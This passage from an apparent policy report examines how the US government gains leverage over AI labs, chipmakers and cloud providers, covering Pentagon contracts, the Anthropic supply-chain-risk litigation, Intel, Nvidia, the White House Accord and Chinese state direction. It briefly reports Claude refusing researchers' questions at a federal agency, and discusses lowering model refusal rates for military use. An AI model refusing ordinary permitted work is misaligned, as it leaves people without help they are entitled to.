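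OpenAI relies on technical controls as well. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it operates and can update, and its cleared employees stay involved. This protects better than a clause alone, because OpenAI might notice a violation and could then block it. However, under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter update that blocked a mission might count as all three. If OpenAI needed approval for such an update, it would no longer have the "full discretion" over its filters that it claims.

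Agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. In July, OpenAI said its three limits still applied, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic work on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary.

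Security clearances also affect who can object. A lab can't supervise a classified deployment without cleared staff, and the government decides who gets a clearance and can withdraw it. Cleared employees aren't allowed to tell uncleared colleagues what they have seen, and this usually applies to uncleared executives too. A lab with thousands of employees might have only a few dozen who know how an agency uses its model. The Army deliberately kept most workers at Hanford ignorant, and the ordinary rules for classified work have a similar effect.

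Labs also make special models for the government. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, built using feedback from national security agencies, refuse less often than the public version when given classified documents or asked about military operations. The newer additions to GenAI.mil are ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says it doesn't supply models without safety training.

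A special version also weakens the lab's legal position. If the government placed a rated order for a model with even fewer refusals, the lab would find it harder to say it had never sold such a product.

The newest contract terms cover the opinions a model expresses. Under guidance from October 2026, contracting officers are to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", principles from one of Trump's executive orders. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor may have 15 business days to respond to a notice that its model has violated these principles, and officials may ask how the company trains the model and moderates its output. Because the government can treat a model's answer as a breach of contract, it has some influence over how labs train their models. Labs might limit the effect to their government versions, but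 they would then have to maintain two models.

### Exclusivity

None of the main agreements is known to be exclusive. Each has several suppliers, and the companies sell to other customers. The Pentagon says one aim of the May agreements is to avoid "AI vendor lock", and under the June memorandum agencies are to buy models from multiple vendors. The terms of the May agreements are secret, so one of them could contain a narrower promise of exclusivity, such as making one company the sole supplier for a particular mission.

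Anthropic had near-exclusivity for a while. Its complaint cites press reports that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems as late as March 2026. Anthropic held this position because it had obtained the approvals before its competitors, and no contract excluded them.

A government is harder to refuse when it has several suppliers. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. The Army used the same method in 1945, when it told ITT that Western Union had agreed to hand over telegrams.

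### How much the labs depend on the money

If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on each lab over two years, each would receive $100 million a year. The table compares this with annualized revenue, which is recent income scaled up to a full year.

| Company | Annualized revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, autumn 2025 | about $0.4 billion | 25% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | about $9 billion | 1.1% |
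| Anthropic, July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $400 billion | 0.03% |

These revenue figures are rough. OpenAI's finance chief gave the figure for 2025, but both figures for 2026 come from press reports, and Reuters got Anthropic's from a single unnamed source. The shares also leave out the May agreements, other federal customers and any secret contracts. Even if the military actually paid ten times more, it would provide only a few percent of Anthropic's or OpenAI's income.

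In 1943 and 1944 the military took roughly 40% of US output, and the War Production Board had closed many civilian markets. To account for 40% of Anthropic's revenue in July 2026, the Pentagon would have to pay it $26 billion a year. That is far more than any known AI contract but only about 3% of annual defense spending, so the government could afford to make a lab dependent on its contracts if it wanted to.

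Revenue understates the dependence of some companies. xAI, the most exposed of the four labs in 2025, now belongs to SpaceX, which also launches military satellites and so could lose more than an AI contract. Amazon is investing up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for its government cloud regions, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). This is more than five times the ceiling of the 2022 cloud contract, which Amazon shares with three competitors. If the government stopped buying, Amazon could not easily rent a secret data center to ordinary customers.

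### Whether buying amounts to integration

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI is coming under government authority, as earlier military technologies did, without anyone having to plan it. In his account, labs are losing their commercial advantage to freely available models while the government builds a separate classified track with its own data and rules. He rightly points out that a government that holds a model's weights no longer depends on the company's policies. His economic argument has held up badly, because Anthropic's revenue has grown several times over since he published it in March 2026, and a lab with that much commercial income doesn't need the Pentagon to survive.

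Such a lab can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. Ordinary customers can also punish a lab for signing. After OpenAI announced its agreement, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and Claude became the most popular app in the country for a time, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days, perhaps partly in response.

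The contracts bring separately owned layers under one direction, but only for the capacity that the government buys. They don't let the Pentagon tell OpenAI what to train next or Amazon which commercial customers to drop. They would be a small start for a government that wanted to direct the whole industry. A faction that wanted to read its opponents' messages would need much less control, and it would inherit accredited data centers, installed models and trained users. The prices and terms already in place would also make it easier to move from ordinary purchases to rated orders.

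When one lab refuses, the government still has other suppliers. It can also threaten the commercial income that lets the lab refuse, because many of the lab's private customers are military contractors. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic told a court that this and related measures put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in the near term.

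## The Anthropic dispute: what happened when one lab refused

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models without limits, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won one case and, so far, lost the other. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mainly on facts that neither side disputed.

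### The demand and the refusal

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy that applied to them allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in force. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits, which were purely contractual.

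In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot portal. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that he thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

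Amodei met Defense Secretary Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from specified government systems and contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later counted it against the government that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Hegseth did not use the act, and doing so would have relied on a disputed reading of it.

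On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the department's terms.

### Orders first, reasons later

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

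Civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute obeyed immediately. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and its central purchasing agency suspended all Anthropic models. The Treasury followed on Monday, March 2.

The Defense Department prepared its reasons afterward. Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they did not reach one. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

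### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 comes from the defense authorization act for 2011, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | Executive agencies generally |
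| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Blocked, March 26 | Left in force, April 8 |
| Ruling on legality | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2018 act directly in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, because the act has its own review procedure. It could challenge the other designation in an ordinary trial court in California, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted. It filed both cases on March 9. The split helped the government because a win for Anthropic in California would leave the designation under the 2018 act in place.

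Both laws also contain procedural safeguards. Section 3252 requires the secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. The 2018 act requires certain steps before the government excludes a supplier, but shortens them in urgent national security cases.

### How the judges disagreed

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She left the department free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

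In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was legal.

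The judges also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. They heard argument on May 19. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. According to Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence, a deployed model does not change, and the company cannot access it. The government later abandoned Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery.

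On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She found no evidence in the record that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The department had also broken its own rules, because the risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

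She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by penalizing Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond, and the First Amendment by punishing it for criticizing the government in public. For the First Amendment finding, she relied on the government's own words. Hegseth had posted about Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael's assessment listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown.

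Anthropic lost one claim based on the 1952 steel seizure case. It argued that no statute or constitutional power allowed a president to order every agency to stop using a company's products, but Lin thought Anthropic had cited too little law to prove that.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that a supply-chain risk under the act does not require hostile intent. It was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also held that the department's failure to follow the required steps was harmless.

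The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Both look weaker in Lin's account. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The assertion about the military operation was a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before February 27 that the company did not object to that use. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that the 2018 act also required malicious intent.

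The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that Anthropic received the designation because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The timing partly supports this view, since Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without being punished. But a contract dispute with one department does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. Lin's explanation fits the breadth of the February orders better, although the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from Defense Department work.

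If another lab refuses, Lin's constitutional ruling protects its right to criticize the government, but she accepted that the department could choose a different supplier. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department can exclude a lab from its whole supply chain because of the lab's usage limits, even if the lab says nothing publicly.

### Where the case stands

The California ruling left the designation under the 2018 act in place, so the military can still exclude Claude from its own contracts and from work that contractors do for it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government "only had to win once". According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

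The department had given itself until September 30 to end all Anthropic-related activities. The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25, nearly seven months after the designation, so even if Anthropic had won, the department would have had almost all the time it wanted to replace Claude.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They objected to a process of "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The technology trade association CCIA also criticized the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk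 and leaving contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it. That forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

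In California, Lin followed her August judgment with a permanent injunction. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) found no further action there after the September ruling. The government's appeal of the preliminary injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

### The order to contractors

Both designations restrict what Anthropic can sell to the military, directly or through a contractor. Hegseth's February 27 post also restricted what other companies could sell to Anthropic. It barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. Lin called this a secondary boycott, which pressures a company through the businesses that deal with it.

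A lab that rents its computing could hardly survive such an order if its suppliers obeyed. Amazon, Anthropic's primary cloud provider, is a military contractor, so it would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If it chose the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of the machines it uses to train Claude and serve customers. Google, Microsoft and Oracle could not have replaced Amazon, because they share the Pentagon's main cloud contract with it. Anthropic could have tried to build its own data centers, but that takes far longer than a lab can go without revenue, and it could not have bought chips from any company that sold to the military.

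The order would also have caused problems for the military. In the same post, Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. But Amazon's Secret cloud hosted Claude for classified work, so if Amazon had cut all ties with Anthropic, it might have had to switch off the service Hegseth wanted to keep.

Amazon and Google do not seem to have cut Anthropic off. Lin's ruling mentions no cloud company that did, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed eight weeks after the post, still listed Google and Amazon Web Services as each owning at least 10% of its stock. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing quickly until at least July, which required a great deal of computing power.

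Businesses that used or resold Claude were more nervous. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that companies were terminating contracts and freezing partnerships. Anthropic estimated that if the restrictions took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the department, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

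The cloud companies had several reasons to wait. The formal designation that followed Hegseth's post was much narrower, and on March 5 Amodei publicly assured customers that it covered only their direct work for the department. In April the D.C. Circuit read it the same way. By then Lin had blocked the broader order, which she did 27 days after Hegseth posted it. Ruining Anthropic would also have damaged Amazon's and Google's own investments. A separation law like Ramzanali's would have removed that reason by forcing them to sell their shares, although Anthropic would still have been a very large customer.

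The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors and stopped defending it, but Hegseth never withdrew it. At the March hearing, government lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against the order and said the department "will take action as needed". Lin noted that the department could enforce such a ban unannounced by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company that lost a contract this way would struggle to prove why, and one that expected to lose a contract might drop the lab without being asked. Allocation under the Defense Production Act could hurt the lab similarly and would have a much stronger legal basis.

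The order is therefore strong evidence that separate ownership gives a government another way to threaten a lab. It is weaker evidence of what suppliers would do under sustained pressure, because Amazon and Google faced the order for only four weeks before a judge blocked it.

### Replacing Anthropic

Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing, but its refusal did not deprive the military of a frontier model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. The May agreements for classified networks included eight companies, but not Anthropic. By the end of August, the portal that Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing about offered models from three of Anthropic's rivals.

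Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities. Both companies still worked with the military, much as other German aircraft makers kept taking orders from the ministry that had taken over Junkers. A refusal by one lab protects the public from a particular use of AI only if the other capable labs also refuse, or if their contracts and safeguards prevent that use.

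Replacing Claude still took the military months, partly because it had been the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The government also soon wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which the company announced in April and offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. Around the same time, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. The designation under the 2018 act was in force at the time. Because nobody else could match Mythos, Anthropic had more bargaining power than in February, when Hegseth could point to other vendors.

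## State shareholdings, boardroom pressure and voluntary accords

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because officials had issued formal orders under specific laws. A president can also influence a company without issuing an order. Since 2025, Donald Trump's administration has taken shares in one chipmaker, pressed the board of another to rehire its chief executive, and persuaded six technology companies to sign a voluntary accord on AI. The companies formally agreed each time, which left courts with little to review.

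### Intel: grants exchanged for shares

Intel is one of the few companies that can make advanced chips in the United States. Under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, the Biden administration had awarded it nearly $8 billion from the Commerce Department and $3 billion from the Defense Department. By the summer of 2025, Intel had repeatedly delayed its planned factory in Ohio. According to Lawfare, it is plausible that the company could no longer meet the terms of its award, a failure that would have let the government reclaim money.

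That August, Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. About two weeks later, on August 22, Trump announced that the government was taking 9.9% of the company, and Tan kept his job.

The government converted about $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel, but not yet paid, into new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. The Commerce Department also sped up its payments and released Intel from its obligations under the grant as far as the law allowed. The government therefore gave up some of its power to make Intel build factories in exchange for a shareholding.

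The government's shares in Intel give it little formal say in the company. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at a fixed price, but it can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. That makes selling the factories less attractive to the other shareholders. Intel warned investors at the time that the government's interests might differ from theirs, and that the government's regulatory powers could limit the company's future deals.

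The legal basis for the government's stake in Intel is thin but hard to challenge. The CHIPS Act authorizes "financial assistance" and gives the Commerce Department broad freedom over contracts, but it does not mention shares. In 2022 two senators proposed an amendment requiring companies to give the government stock or warrants in exchange for grants, but the Senate never adopted it. Lawfare calls the administration's probable reading of the law expansive but not implausible, and notes that Intel is unlikely to sue over a deal it signed.

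A majority stake might be harder to defend, because a 1945 law requires an agency to have specific authority from Congress to acquire a corporation that will act as a government agency. The administration has other ways to take smaller stakes. The Pentagon apparently relied on Title III of the Defense Production Act when it agreed to take stock and warrants amounting to 15% of MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

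The separation proposals would not stop a government from holding shares in a chipmaker, a cloud company and a lab at once. Ramzanali's bill restricts cloud companies, and Jayapal's framework restricts cross-holdings among AI companies, so the state might be the only investor that could lawfully own part of every layer.

### US Steel: a veto with almost no ownership

The US government has more formal power over US Steel than over Intel, although it owns a much smaller share of US Steel. In 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel wanted to buy US Steel and needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the committee set conditions on a takeover and lets the president block it. The administration made clear it would allow the purchase only if the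 government received a "golden share", a single share with special rights.

According to Lawfare, the US government's golden share in US Steel gives it a permanent say over certain decisions, including moving the company's legal home abroad, reducing planned investments and relocating jobs. Nippon Steel, which owns the company, gets the profits. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Press reports said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned the company that the government would use its veto.

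A similar share in a cloud company could let the government block the closure of a data center or its sale to a buyer the government disliked, but not order the company to train a model. CFIUS has no role in a purely American deal. It might review an investment in a lab by a foreign state's fund, but generally only if the fund gained control or certain other rights, such as a board seat.

### Nvidia: eleven days in November

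The government didn't need shares to influence Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the links. The board accepted his resignation on November 11, 2026, and the company announced it the next day. On November 17 the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring him back. On November 22 they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to company filings described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

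Nvidia announced the reinstatement on November 23. The company said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, based on that input, that Huang's return posed no national security risk. It did not say who gave the input or what they told the directors.

Trump was less discreet, telling CNBC, "I spoke to them, let me put it that way", and adding that he had convinced the directors and assured them about national security, according to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*. His contact with the board is therefore on record in his own words, but other parts of the story rest on weaker evidence or are in dispute.

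| Claim | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's persuasion changed the board's mind | Trump | Huang denies that the president pressured the board |
| Trump joined a board meeting by telephone | Semafor, from anonymous sourcing | Trump declined to say |
| Vice President JD Vance called the board to urge reinstatement | Representative Ro Khanna, describing Huang's testimony | Vance's spokesman did not immediately comment |
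| Pentagon leaders discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage | The Washington Post, citing three unnamed people | The Pentagon says this never happened |

The board reinstated Huang only five days after ruling out his return, which suggests that the government's intervention mattered. But the directors had commercial reasons too. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and many employees and investors had signed a petition to bring him back. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the shares rose more than 31% on the day of the announcement. Trump said that the directors were easy to convince once the share price began to drop, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

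The directors also needed the intelligence agencies' help to judge whether Huang's return would endanger national security. DuPont was in a similar position in 1942, when it could not check how close Germany was to a bomb. The directors got their assessment from an administration whose president wanted a particular answer. The assessment may still be right, but senators from both parties have asked which officials gave it and on what basis.

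Some of the pressure began in the industry. Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, cites a Financial Times report that influential people in Silicon Valley had lobbied Trump and Vance on Huang's behalf. Company leaders may have recruited the state in this case, so a state-linked coalition can start with companies as well as with officials who want something from them.

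The episode changed who runs Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI processors, but did not direct any of its chips to anyone. Nvidia's chief executive now partly owes his job to the president. Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Nobody has produced evidence that Trump did. If Trump later asked for a favor and Huang agreed, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he had done so for business reasons.

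Congress could examine the intervention only after it had succeeded. Huang answered questions from House members for nearly 12 hours on December 1, and Representative Gregory Meeks plans public hearings with board members and officials once Democrats take control in January. Lawmakers may find few written records, since Huang testified that he had regularly deleted messages, including his correspondence with Trump, though he promised to keep future messages.

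### Why an export license is the stronger threat

The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, took part in the discussions about the Defense Production Act during the weekend before Huang's return. The act gives no power to appoint a chief executive. An unnamed administration official told the paper that the government could instead use it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the talks as a threat. It is unclear whether anyone at Nvidia heard about them in time.

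Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the act at the American Enterprise Institute, sees no basis in it for filling Nvidia's order book with government work. He told the Post that export controls would work better, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* (2026). His argument is persuasive, because a supplier still receives its regular price for a rated order, so the order would annoy Nvidia's other customers more than it would reduce Nvidia's income. When the government refuses an export license, Nvidia loses the sale unless it can find another buyer for the chips. Officials can also delay a decision, which gives the company no order to challenge.

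In August 2025 Trump asked Huang for 20% in exchange for licenses to sell certain AI chips in China. Huang asked for 15% instead, and Trump agreed. The government granted the licenses two days later, according to The New York Times' *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry* (2025). It planned a similar charge for AMD, a smaller competitor. The government had never before collected fees for export licenses, and the legality of the arrangement was unclear.

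Intel, Nvidia and AMD have different shareholders and compete with each other. In a single month, the US president demanded the removal of Intel's chief executive, acquired a tenth of the company for the government, and set a price for Nvidia's and AMD's access to China. Separate ownership did not prevent this, because all three companies needed something from the same government. Anne Harrison, an economist at Berkeley, told the Times that this was "intervention into who runs companies".

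This kind of leverage is stronger over chipmakers, which depend heavily on licenses, tariffs and subsidies, than over a frontier lab that earns most of its money from American businesses. The administration did, however, restrict exports of two Anthropic models in 2026. Leverage also has limits. Trump failed to remove Tan, and his threats did not make Anthropic drop its two prohibitions.

### The White House Accord

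On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord is one page long. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

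- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", and Trump described the approach as self-policing. If a company publicly promised an audit and never arranged one, the Federal Trade Commission might still file a complaint against it for misleading customers, but only if the commission were willing to act.

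The signatories also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. The Accord does not appear to be a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, so it would have neither that section's antitrust defense nor its safeguards.

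### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It must consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organizations, among others, and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days run from October 4, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

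The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four members of a group, who answer to the president and his chief of staff. The announcement gave the group no power to give companies orders, but its members already have considerable power in their own jobs.

Jay Clayton, who leads it, is the director of national intelligence and one of the two officials who write the certifications for Section 702 surveillance. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the antitrust laws that the companies' standards meetings might break. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the risk assessment used against it. Scott Kupor heads the government's personnel office, which blocked Claude on the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using it.

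### Coordination for safety or a channel for direction

The Accord's four duties are about safety, and regular meetings are a sensible way to agree on how to fulfil them. Companies that test models for the same dangers can learn from each other's methods, and auditors need a standard to audit against. The independent auditors and directors could also make a company harder to misuse, because more people outside its management would see what its models were doing.

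Officials could also use the same meetings to direct the industry. The six signatories cover all three layers of the AI stack, with Nvidia selling chips, Google selling cloud computing, and five of the six developing models. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign, so the forum could not organize most rented computing. An official who attended could still raise a request with Nvidia and several labs on the same afternoon. The War Production Board restricted what its industry committees could do, but the one-page Accord has no comparable rules for its meetings, and all its signatories are large companies.

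As written, the Accord coordinates safety work, and no public evidence shows that the government has used it for anything else. It would no longer be only a safety agreement if the meetings moved from testing methods to questions such as who gets scarce chips or which customers a lab should serve. The companies could make such a shift easier to detect by publishing agendas and minutes and inviting outside observers. A company that disliked the direction of the meetings could legally leave, but it would still need contracts and export licenses from the same administration.

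## China: party and state direction of separately owned AI companies

Chinese officials direct AI companies largely without owning them. They have told private companies which chips to buy and which employees need permission to travel abroad, often at closed meetings or in unpublished notices. China has no rule separating the layers of the AI stack, so some of these companies span the whole stack while others work in a single layer. Both kinds have received the same instructions. Companies have usually obeyed direct orders, but they have found other ways to get foreign computing power. Officials have also changed their minds several times.

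### Who owns the companies

The largest private technology companies are integrated. State ownership is heaviest in chip manufacturing and telecommunications.

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend | Huawei Cloud | Pangu | Employees, through a trade union body |
| Alibaba | T-Head | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | Public shareholders |
| Tencent | Backs Enflame | Tencent Cloud | Hunyuan | Public shareholders |
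| ByteDance | Own designs | Volcano Engine | Doubao | Founders, staff and outside investors |
| Cambricon | Designs AI chips | None | None | Its founder, a state research body and public shareholders |
| SMIC | Makes chips for others | None | None | State-owned companies and public shareholders |
| China Telecom | None | Tianyi Cloud | TeleChat | Mostly the central government |
| DeepSeek | None | None | DeepSeek | Controlled by its founder |
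| Moonshot AI | None | None | Kimi | Private investors, including Alibaba |

Chinese chip designers increasingly depend on SMIC, whose output is the scarcest part of the domestic supply. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders after changes to American rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, and SMIC has struggled to expand. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that government officials had begun to decide who received SMIC's output and were putting Huawei first.

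### The instruments

The government's main semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014, largely from the finance ministry and state banks. It usually takes minority stakes, including one in SMIC. These stakes give officials influence over which factories get built, but officials have had trouble controlling the fund itself. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several of its managers.

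State investors also hold small special shares, often about 1%, that come with board rights. In 2021 a company linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A state fund bought a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both subsidiaries run media businesses, so the shares are better evidence of control over content than over AI research.

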